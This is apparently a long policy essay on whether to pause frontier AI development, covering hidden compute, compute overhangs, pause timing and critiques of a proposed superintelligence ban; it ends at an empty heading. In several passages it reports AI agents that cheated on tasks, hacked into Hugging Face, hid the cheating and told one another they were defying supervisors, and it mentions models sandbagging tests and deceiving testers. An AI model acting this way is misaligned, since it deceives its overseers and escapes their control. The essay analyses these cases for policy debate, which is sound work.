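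Small-scale research would be easier to hide, as the Soviet biology programme was. A few dozen people looking for better training methods wouldn't need a building that stands out in satellite images, and their computers might look like any other company's. What they could do with their discoveries would depend on how many chips they could hide. With today's methods, 1,000 hidden H100s would take about 32 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size assumed earlier for a dangerous model. If secret research cut the compute needed to a tenth, the same chips could do it in about three years.

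The possibility of secret cheating is a fairly weak objection to a treaty that lasts a few years, because a cheater would probably need a site large enough for inspectors to find. The objection becomes strong over several decades, unless governments could also control research.

The objection is strongest when one country pauses alone. If the United States paused indefinitely without China, it would give up its lead, and much of the danger would remain. Many supporters of a pause accept this, which is why Scher and colleagues want a treaty and Lifland would make a long American halt depend on talks with China.

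## Whether a pause would make AI safer or more dangerous

Even a worldwide pause that everyone obeyed would achieve little if AI were no safer when it ended. Many critics expect AI to be more dangerous afterwards. They argue that researchers can't learn to align systems that nobody is allowed to build, and that chips and better methods would accumulate during the pause and let developers advance suddenly once it ended.

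### Belrose's case that alignment needs new models

Nora Belrose gave the fullest version of the argument about research in 2023. She wrote that nobody gets a complicated system right at the first attempt, so AI developers, like other engineers, have to watch what goes wrong, fix it and try again. She argued that a pause would break this loop because alignment researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align well. Users could still trick GPT-4 into writing harmful things, but she didn't count this as misalignment, since people can trick a well-meaning human assistant too.

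Belrose compared a pause to the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and ran a few toy experiments. By her account, this achieved very little. She wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had admitted its efforts failed, and that most people in the field had come to see Stuart Russell's "assistance games", in which a machine has to work out what a person wants, as irrelevant to modern AI. She thought some of the theory had done harm by spreading plausible mistakes that no experiment could correct.

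In Belrose's view, alignment went much better after 2020. Developers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, to turn hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. RLHF arguably makes models more capable as well as better behaved. Belrose concluded that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so a government could not stop one and expect the other to do well.

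She also expected trial and error to work because developers can read and change every number in a model, whereas parents can't see or edit what happens in a child's brain. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the model's score. A secret plan to kill people wouldn't improve the score, so she expected training to remove it.

RLHF weakens her historical argument, because it comes from the years she dismissed. Paul Christiano and his colleagues published an early version in 2017, when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The example supports her claim that alignment research needs experiments. But the researchers invented the method on systems far weaker than those developers now train with it, which she doubted anyone could do during a pause.

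The argument about training is also incomplete, because cheating often improves a model's score, and training then strengthens the cheating. According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models repeatedly cheated to complete tasks and that this behaviour led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have changed any parameter in those models, but someone had to notice the problem first.

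A defender of Belrose could answer that nobody would have learned about this behaviour if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-4. That is true, and a good argument against a pause in 2023. But if a pause began now, researchers could study far more capable agents, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face. They have hardly started to understand these agents.

People inside AI companies have a related worry about their own work. *The Checklist*, an essay on what an AI company must do to succeed at safety, makes staying close to the frontier a top priority, because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. This is a reason for a careful company not to stop alone, but in a worldwide halt the frontier would stay where it was and no company's safety team would fall behind.

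### "Pause to do what?"

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause and quoted Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, on how the agents behind the attack had organised themselves. Patel replied that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. Tech Times UK reports that he asked "Pause to do what?" and objected that anyone calling for a pause should be able to explain its purpose.

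Patel would support a pause just before an "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems might improve their successors very quickly. Developers would use the pause to make sure that the systems about to start this process were closely monitored, reliably aligned and able to align the next generation. He objects to a pause that begins before those systems exist.

Amodei writes that in 2023 he thought extra time made little sense, because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he thought, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI goes wrong. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained them even a year or two before models reached critical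 levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment.

Amodei (2026) has changed his mind about the value of having more time, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian governments would build advanced AI first. But if current models are as informative as he says, that undercuts Belrose's claim that research would stall without new ones, at least for the first few years of a pause.

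Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, has given one of the more specific answers to Patel's question. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes his list of what he would like to do with slower development:

- Get much better at interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal numbers.
- Build up independent auditors and give them plenty of practice at inspecting AI companies.
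- Investigate individual cases of misbehaviour in depth, with outside help.
- Develop stronger ways to control AI systems that might be misaligned.
- Put a lot of effort into automating alignment research, and point powerful AI at the most ambitious projects.
- Work out how to govern superintelligence, and prepare for biological attacks.

Little of this requires a model more capable than today's. Auditors need practice, and biosecurity needs equipment and staff, all of which take time however good the models are. Automated alignment research is the exception. If today's models are not quite good enough to do it, a halt would keep them that way, and Belrose's objection would apply in full.

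Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, favors a narrower pause. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the American companies would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. This conditional pause has a fairly definite purpose, and the security work doesn't depend on having better models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes a somewhat longer pause, lasting until alignment was ready as well.

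Alignment is a much less definite goal. Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion. Lifland, who wants many years of slowdown, doubts that a year or two would be enough even with AI speeding up the research.

Milder measures would gain far less time. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Lifland and his colleagues modelled this rule, generously assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, and found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout,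 and a six-week delay to one large training run would gain only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that Amodei's rule would have to be much stricter to gain the year or two he wants.

Patel supports the waiting period, but according to AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, he wants the 60 days to start only when the company releases the model to the public. If a model isn't safe enough for customers, he reasons, it certainly isn't safe enough to build its successor. Belrose might like this addition, since public release would preserve some of the feedback that critics of a pause fear losing. Millions of users find faults that a company's own testers miss.

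### How much a year or two would reduce the risk

Nobody has measured how quickly alignment research lowers the risk of catastrophe, but a few people have offered estimates. In one exchange on LessWrong, a critic of pauses gave a 4% chance that AI would directly cause human extinction in the next 30 years. He doubted that a one-year pause would reduce that risk much, because he thought safety research depends on constant feedback from new technology and its real-world use.

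The person who replied to him put the chance of extinction only slightly higher, at 6%, but put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at 30%. He thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut the takeover risk by about a half, or perhaps a third. The pause would begin when AI could do all the work relevant to safety, and would stop only improvements in general capability. People could still use AI, and developers could still make it cheaper and faster.

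He argued that the feedback the critic valued might disappear anyway. AI could go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year, possibly in less than four months. People would then have to hand over alignment work to AI systems they had hardly had time to test. Without a pause, they might have a few months for the most important research and devote about 7% of their effort to it. A pause could give them two years and let them devote 70%.

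That comes to roughly 100 times as much work. His estimate is right if each tenfold increase in work removes between 18% and 29% of the remaining risk, since two such increases leave between two-thirds and half of it. These rates are guesses, though not wildly optimistic ones. The estimate also treats time and effort as interchangeable, but some research takes years however much effort goes into it.

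Joseph Carlsmith has worked out how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the chance of a disaster unrelated to AI ending civilisation at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he concludes, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The threshold is at the low end for people who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, and at the high end for those who care mainly about people now alive.

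A two-year pause that removed a third to a half of a 30% takeover risk would lower the risk by 5 to 7.5 percentage points per year of delay. That is well above Carlsmith's threshold, even if a takeover killed only half of humanity, as the LessWrong commenter expected. For the critic who put the risk at 4%, a two-year pause that halved it would gain one point per year, which is roughly break-even for people now alive. If the pause removed only a tenth of that risk, the gain would be 0.2 points per year, and only someone who gave great weight to future generations should accept the delay.

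The same reasoning is a problem for an indefinite pause. Carlsmith thinks a pause should easily meet his threshold for a few years, while researchers can do the easiest work, but perhaps not for decades. A 30% risk can't fall by one percentage point a year for more than 30 years, and in practice the rate would drop long before that. At some point researchers would have learned most of what they could from today's models, and Belrose would be right that they needed new ones.

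Supporters of a very long halt can answer Patel differently. Some of them don't expect any research on present-day AI to make superintelligence safe. Carlsmith notes that they could use the time to develop ways of making human researchers more capable, and those researchers could then return to the problem. This might well take decades, so it would at least give people useful work to do during an indefinite pause. But enhancing human researchers is also an unsolved problem, and even the enhanced researchers might eventually need advanced AI systems to experiment on.

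A stranger objection is that a pause could damage the attitudes of AI systems. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, calls solving alignment during a pause "a pipe dream". antra argues that measures designed to keep people in charge would push AI systems to see humans as adversaries, and that this could ruin alignment methods that would otherwise have worked. Models may learn something from how people talk about controlling them. But if AI systems would turn hostile because governments postponed building their successors, that seems a strong reason not to build those successors yet.

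### How an overhang would build up

The idea of an overhang is older than the proposals for a pause. Christiano once defended working on RLHF by arguing that without it people would underestimate what AI could do, and progress would be slower for a while and faster later. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* rejects this argument because progress compounds. A small early acceleration can bring the first lethal system, and so the deadline for solving alignment, much closer.

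One argument against a pause has three premises. The first is that factories keep making AI chips while the law stops developers from using them for larger training runs. The second is that researchers keep finding better training methods. The third is that the pause ends abruptly, so developers can use all the new chips and methods at once.

Belrose calculated in 2023 that if chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, it would be 16 times as high after ten years and 256 times as high after twenty. The world's computing power is growing much faster, because companies also spend more each year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Three more years at that rate would make it about 16 times as large, and the computing power of the total stock of chips would grow by about as much.

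Better methods multiply this figure. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, the same chips could do the work of 27 times as many after three years. With the extra chips, the total jump would be about 420-fold. If a ban on research held the improvement to 1.2-fold a year, the jump would be about 27-fold, mostly from the extra chips.

AI would be no more advanced after a three-year pause than it would have been without one. Without the pause, developers would make the same progress in smaller steps over those three years, and researchers could study the models at each step. A pause would give researchers three more years with today's models but much less time with each new one afterward. Whether that is better depends on whether the extra time with today's models is more useful than the lost time with later ones.

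Belrose thinks a pause would be a terrible trade if it led to a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because she thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such jumps. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use a well-tested system to help align the next. If it is far more capable, nobody may be able to correct a mistake. Many people who are much more pessimistic than Belrose agree with her about the danger of sudden jumps. Yudkowsky, for example, mainly fears that people will have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt.

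But Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual if governments left it alone, and that assumption looks much weaker now that AI companies use AI to build its successors. Mowshowitz quotes Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, who expects that once companies fully automate AI development, capabilities will advance as much each day as they now do in three to six months. If he is even roughly right, continuing without a pause would produce a more sudden jump than the overhang from a three-year pause. Belrose's objection still mostly holds if Hammond is wrong and progress would stay gradual.

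Automation also gives critics a stronger version of the overhang argument. Developers could use the extra chips to run automated AI researchers as well as to train models. A company with 16 times as many chips could run about 16 times as many copies of its best AI researcher, so an intelligence explosion that started after the pause might be faster than one that started today. Patel warned Sanders that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a halt.

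### Whether companies would keep buying chips

The 16-fold figure assumes that companies would keep buying chips at a rapidly growing rate for three years while the law stopped them from training better models. Some demand would certainly survive, because companies need chips to run their existing models, and use of those models would probably keep spreading.

Other demand would disappear. Patel's *Dylan Patel* (2026), an interview with a semiconductor analyst, discusses how AI companies are shifting chips from serving customers to training as they get closer to automating their research. Both speakers expect total investment in AI to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. A legal halt would remove much of the reason for that investment, though long contracts and half-finished buildings would sustain some spending for a while.

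The size of the overhang depends heavily on how far spending would fall. This table assumes that a dollar keeps buying 49% more performance each year, as it has since 2023, and ignores chips that wear out:

| Spending on AI chips during a three-year pause | Total computing power at the end, compared with today |
|---|---|
| Keeps growing as it does now | 16 times |
| Stays at today's level | 6 times |
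| Falls by half at once | 3.7 times |
| Falls by 90% at once | 1.5 times |
| Stops | No change |

Nobody knows which row is most realistic. If investors expected a pause to end on a known date, spending might hardly fall, because companies would want to be ready for the restart. An indefinite pause would give companies much less reason to stockpile chips that lose value every year. So the overhang would grow for longer under an indefinite pause, but probably more slowly.

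Critics also can't rely fully on two of their objections at once: that a halt would frighten investors away from AI for a decade, as some fear, and that it would leave many unused chips when it ended. Companies would keep buying chips through the halt only if investors still believed in AI.

Progress on training methods depends less on investment. In the same conversation about pause scenarios, antra argues that small groups do little research on training methods today mainly because they expect the frontier companies to get there first. If the law stopped those companies, that research would become more attractive to everyone else, including people working in secret. antra expects that somebody would break any regulation of training within three or four years. antra gives no calculation for that estimate, but the incentive seems real.

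### Ways to prevent a sudden jump

Governments could limit the supply of chips as well as their use. Belrose thought this was politically much harder than restricting software, because graphics chips also go into games consoles and scientific computers. The most powerful AI chips are now specialised products made in a handful of factories, so governments could restrict them without affecting games consoles. The draft treaty doesn't cap their number, but it would require new ones to go only to monitored data centers. Sanders's earlier moratorium on building data centers would address the problem more directly, at least in the United States, because AI chips are of little use without buildings and electricity.

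A limit on chips would also make existing AI more expensive to use, and it would not restrict work on better methods. One LessWrong commenter estimated how much time a limit would gain, using Epoch AI's figures of four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute and threefold yearly gains from better methods. If dangerous AI were five years away, freezing compute at today's level would delay it by about seven more years. With tenfold yearly gains from better methods, the delay would be just over three years. If dangerous AI were only one year away, the freeze would gain between eight and 17 months. A freeze would probably also slow the search for better methods, so these estimates are probably too low.

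Lifting the limits in stages is the more popular remedy, but avoiding a sudden jump in the size of training runs would require a long period of limited growth after the pause. If a three-year pause left 16 times as many chips as before, and companies kept adding to them at the present rate, developers whose training runs could grow fourfold a year would need almost six years to catch up with the chips available. If governments allowed tenfold growth, it would take two years.

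Belrose doubted that governments would manage to phase out a pause gradually. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, and the closer they came, the stronger the pressure would be to lift every limit at once. She also pointed out that even a gradual phase-out would make hardware available to developers faster than it would have been without a pause. Both are good objections to a pause by one country or a few. Under a worldwide agreement with working inspections, the pressure would be weaker, and governments could negotiate how fast the hardware available to developers grew.

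Carlsmith would have developers show at each level of capability that the next step was safe enough, and would let the standards change if unapproved projects were catching up. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause after which the race resumes as before. The overhang of unused chips matters less under his arrangement because the rules would not all end on one day, but the chips would still be there if the agreement collapsed.

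The last remedy is to keep the pause in place until researchers have solved alignment, so that a jump would no longer be dangerous. This is close to what supporters of an indefinite pause want. It works if the pause lasts long enough, but the overhang grows the longer it lasts. Critics fear that a war or another crisis would eventually force governments to abandon the pause after decades of unused progress had built up. By then the pause would also have erased the leading companies' advantage, so more developers would start from the same position and each would have more reason to neglect safety.

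That danger is a good reason to prefer a three-year pause to a thirty-year one if research would be equally successful in both. It doesn't apply to a pause that breaks down gradually. Some commenters replying to Belrose in 2023 thought that limits on training might hold while better methods slowly brought AI up to human level anyway. Nobody would then ever lift a ban, so there would be no sudden release.

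### Whether to save the pause for later

Patel's position implies that governments should save a pause until it will do the most good, as does Bostrom's case for a short pause just before full use. The public may also accept restrictions more readily when the danger is plain, and an early pause that seemed pointless might make people less willing to accept another.

Researchers disagree about when that moment will come. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who thinks it is too early to pause, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. A pause now would probably come more than a decade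 too soon if Erdil is right, while Kokotajlo's forecast leaves little time to prepare for one.

Several people at or close to the frontier think the time to slow down or stop is near. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who doubts that any company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further, arguing that it is no longer rational for anyone at a leading AI company to work on making models more capable, and that each company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz, who quotes Irving, doesn't yet agree, but wrote that he had become much less confident in his disagreement over the previous two weeks.

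Peter Barnett, the researcher who helped draft the treaty, objects to waiting on different grounds. In *The Closing Window*, which he published in June 2026, he argues that governments might no longer be able to restrain AI by the time they wanted to. Peter Barnett identifies 15 ways this could happen and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| How hard to reverse | Developments that could end governments' control |
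|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Much better training methods; a new and far more efficient kind of AI; the building of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of such a model; the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help |
| Difficult | Too many untracked chips; chip production in too many places; training across many small sites; a failed ban on research; economies that depend on AI; a world with more rival powers or a war between the largest |
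| Reversible | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to accept inspections; the lack of a credible threat against violators |

Several of these developments make others worse. More untracked chips, for example, make better training methods more dangerous, because more people can use those methods. Barnett also warns that nobody knows where the points of no return are. He advises governments to act early because they might recognise one only after passing it.

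The steps he recommends are modest. Governments would find out who owns AI chips, require new chips to report their location, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, fund better monitoring, make companies disclose what their models can do, and start talking to China. He says none of this amounts to a halt. Someone who wants to delay the pause could support all of it, since it would make a later pause possible.

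His argument therefore supports preparing early more strongly than pausing early. But preparation has a limit. The five developments in his table that he considers almost impossible to reverse all concern research and models, and registering chips would not prevent any of them. Of his recommendations, the disclosure rules would do the most to warn a government before a company built a dangerous model. But they would work only if the company's tests could detect such a model, and METR's review of Anthropic gives reason to doubt that.

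How long to wait depends on the chance that a pause will still be possible later. Suppose the public will accept only one two-year pause, which would halve the risk at the ideal moment but cut it by only a quarter now. Waiting is then better only if governments have more than a 50% chance of imposing the pause at the right time. Erdil's expectation of enough warning is reasonable, but Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. The United States and China have not yet agreed on which incidents they should warn each other about.

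## Objections to the bans proposed so far, and what critics want instead

Much of the argument about a pause depends on details that only a bill or treaty can settle, such as which models it covers and who may lift it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress on 23 September 2026, is specific enough to evaluate. Some of its critics want strict AI regulation and would accept a pause of several years.

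### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

The bill contains three restrictions:

| Restriction | Systems it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Those that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | No end date |
| Ban on precursors | Those with any one of six listed traits | No end date |
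| Pause on advanced AI | Those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules |

The bill's text, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, defines superintelligence more narrowly than the sponsors did when they announced their definition three weeks earlier. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar had included any system that could match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks".

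The ban on precursors covers much more. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) report that the six traits include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
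- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Once the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company.

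The condition for ending the pause is more about administration than safety. A president who disliked the pause could hire staff quickly and issue weak rules, and development would resume with AI no safer than before. A hostile Senate could prolong the pause by refusing to confirm the department's head. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, and the agency opened within a year, but the Senate didn't confirm its first director until 2013.

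Sanders's earlier moratorium on data centers is even more open-ended. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a clause that keeps the moratorium in force until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it. Congress could pass comprehensive AI safety legislation and still leave the moratorium in place if the legislation didn't expressly end it.

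### Whether the bill would ban today's models

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. The sponsors' press release supports this reading, because it warns that today's models can hack into computers and automate research into building smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, and the bill would ban any model that has even one.

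These are the main tests in the bill, applied to the leading models of 2026:

| Test | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Beats people in most domains or tasks | Depends on which tasks and which people the regulator chooses | Unclear |
| Could destroy or disempower humanity | METR judged in October that the models were not yet capable of causing a catastrophe | No |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | AI companies say their models do a growing share of this work | Probably |
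| Gets round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Deceives humans | The same agents tried to hide their cheating | Yes |

Axios adds that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, so it is hard to call the deception an accident.

The research trait needs more argument. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reports that two leading companies disclosed in the same week of September how much their AI helps build the next version. That month, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Reason cites a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration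 came from using AI in research.

Suppose the earlier pace was 1 and the new pace is 2. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, the pace without AI would be below 1.5, so AI has sped up progress by more than a third. Lawyers could argue for years about whether this counts as "greatly". Reason points out that "automate" in the same clause has no such qualifier.

Read literally, the bill would therefore make it illegal to develop, fund, possess or deploy today's leading models, even inside the companies that built them. The pause's threshold is also low. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The European Union also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but developers who cross it take on extra duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting, and do not have to stop.

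A ban on possession would make the medical objection much stronger. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families, but that concerns future models. Most proposed pauses would let doctors keep the AI they have. Read literally, this bill could also take existing models away from patients. Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, runs on general models that the bill might outlaw.

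Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. A court might well read the text more narrowly than Reason does, since Congress would be unlikely to want to criminalize every hospital that uses a chatbot. But people who could face 20 years in prison under the law need to know in advance what it forbids.

Reason also complains that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows about a serious risk and ignores it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, note that dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably as developers build larger models. An engineer might train a model and only then discover that it can hack, and a prosecutor could say she had known this might happen. But if the law punished only intentional violations, companies would have a reason not to look for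 dangerous abilities. A clear duty to test, with protection for anyone who reports a bad result, would deal with both problems.

The magazine also objects more generally that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because governments already stop people from keeping explosives that have hurt nobody. But the bill's list of traits is too broad. A model that bluffs at poker deceives humans, for example, and it isn't clear that the bill would exempt it.

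The sponsors cite these traits as reasons to act, so they may not regard a ban on current models as a mistake. In November, however, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, until people have better control of the process. He thought it might attract Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the original bill, which uses the term once without defining it.

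### Marcus's case against a permanent ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the United States needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) still wants one, and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. He opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI because he thinks it is too broad and certain to leave the country behind.

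He published this on the day of the first announcement, before the bill's text was available, but his complaint about permanence still applies to the text. Even if a company solved alignment completely and proved it to everyone's satisfaction, it would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the law. Even some supporters don't seem to consider permanence essential. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill, as calling a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

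The sponsors have a partial answer on China. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But that treaty bound both countries, whereas the bill would bind American companies whether or not China agreed to a ban. Roll Call reports that Casar, discussing this objection, said no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't answer the objection about China.

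Marcus also calls the proposal naive about benchmarking, or measuring what AI can do. Suppose the department picks 100 tasks, and a model beats the average worker at 70 of them but the best specialist at only 20. The model would count as superintelligent only if the department compared it with the average worker. Developers could also train a model to do badly on whichever tasks the department chose. Marcus fears that authoritarians would manipulate the rules, and a vague definition of superintelligence would help an official who wanted to ban one company's model and approve a friend's.

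His last complaint is that the proposal focuses on hypothetical dangers at the expense of current ones. This criticism fits the text as introduced less well, because hacking and deception are among the traits it bans.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, that would let developers keep building narrow tools, as well as systems well below the frontier in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build more intelligent, general and autonomous systems only after demonstrating "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet, and so a reason to do the research.

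Aguirre's rule may differ less from an indefinite pause than he suggests. If nobody could meet its standard for 15 years, it would be an indefinite pause by Matthew Barnett's definition. If the United States adopted the rule and China ignored it, the United States would also fall behind. The rule's advantage is that an expert body could lift the restriction one system at a time, without waiting for Congress.

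### Whether a ban would backfire politically

Some people who take the danger seriously worry that campaigners will damage their own cause. If governments imposed a pause too early and nothing happened, the public might ignore the next warning.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in a 2009 study that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the tornado warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Everyone can see when a tornado fails to arrive, but if an AI pause ended without a catastrophe, supporters would say the pause had worked and critics would say there had never been any danger.

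The 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause, is the closest thing to a test with AI. The companies did not pause, no disaster followed, and politicians now take such warnings more seriously than they did then. This suggests that an unsuccessful call for a pause does little lasting damage. It is much weaker evidence about an actual pause, because the letter took nothing from the public. A halt that delayed medicines and wiped out people's savings might leave a great deal of resentment.

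A second worry is that frightened legislators write bad laws, and the Sanders-Casar bill gives this worry some support. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. The sponsors announced their bill eight days later and introduced the text less than three weeks after that, without defining "recursive self-improvement". Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government later used one section of it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section had not authorised this.

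Fear has also produced good laws. In 1937 a poisonous liquid antibiotic killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required drug companies to show that new medicines were safe before selling them. By then legislators had been arguing over a drug bill for five years, so they already had a proposal worked out when the disaster came. This is a reason to draft AI legislation carefully now, including bills that nobody expects to pass soon.

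Critics also fear that a radical bill would turn AI safety into a party issue and block milder rules. So far there is more evidence against this than for it. Axios notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have united against data centers, and both attended a conference on AI in September. A Democrat and a Republican in the House jointly introduced a bill to monitor self-improving AI. But in a poll Cappelletti cites, the share of Americans very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year, and Democrats accounted for much of the rise. Opinions about loss of control may divide people differently, though.

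Some campaigners hope instead that a demand for a total ban will make moderate regulation look reasonable. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this idea in two online experiments about the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. Radical groups increased support for moderate ones through their tactics, such as damaging property, but not through their more radical demands. A senator who introduces a bill has a radical aim but uses conventional tactics, so these experiments give little reason to expect him to add much support for moderate regulation.

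The groups closest to the sponsors are already divided. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary.

### How a conditional pause would work

Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill closer to what Marcus wants. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist. The ban would start as soon as the law took effect, without waiting for a sign of danger, and when it ended would depend largely on what counted as a safeguard.

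Alaga and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose a scheme with a condition at both ends:

1. Testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

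The proposed pause could rely on public pressure, an agreement between companies, one auditor who tests everyone's models, or law. The third step, in which other companies also stop, is the important one. If only the company that found a problem had to stop, it would lose ground to competitors for having tested honestly.

OpenAI took roughly the second step on its own when it paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. Amodei writes that every frontier company should act as though the incident had happened to it. This scheme would also have required his company and others to stop related work, which his own plan does not.

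Aviation offers an encouraging precedent for ending a pause. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Investigators knew which system had caused the crashes, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the plane fly again 20 months later, once Boeing had changed the flight-control software and airlines had a plan to retrain pilots. But if a language model deceived its testers, perhaps nobody would know what to repair. The pause would then end only if somebody lowered the standard or made a scientific advance.

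Failing a test is also different from being dangerous. A strict test might stop development over something harmless, while a lenient one might never stop it, and companies that help write the tests would prefer ones they can pass. A supporter of an indefinite pause can fairly object that the scheme lets developers continue until they build something dangerous, and relies on them to notice when they have.

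### Testing with the power to block a release

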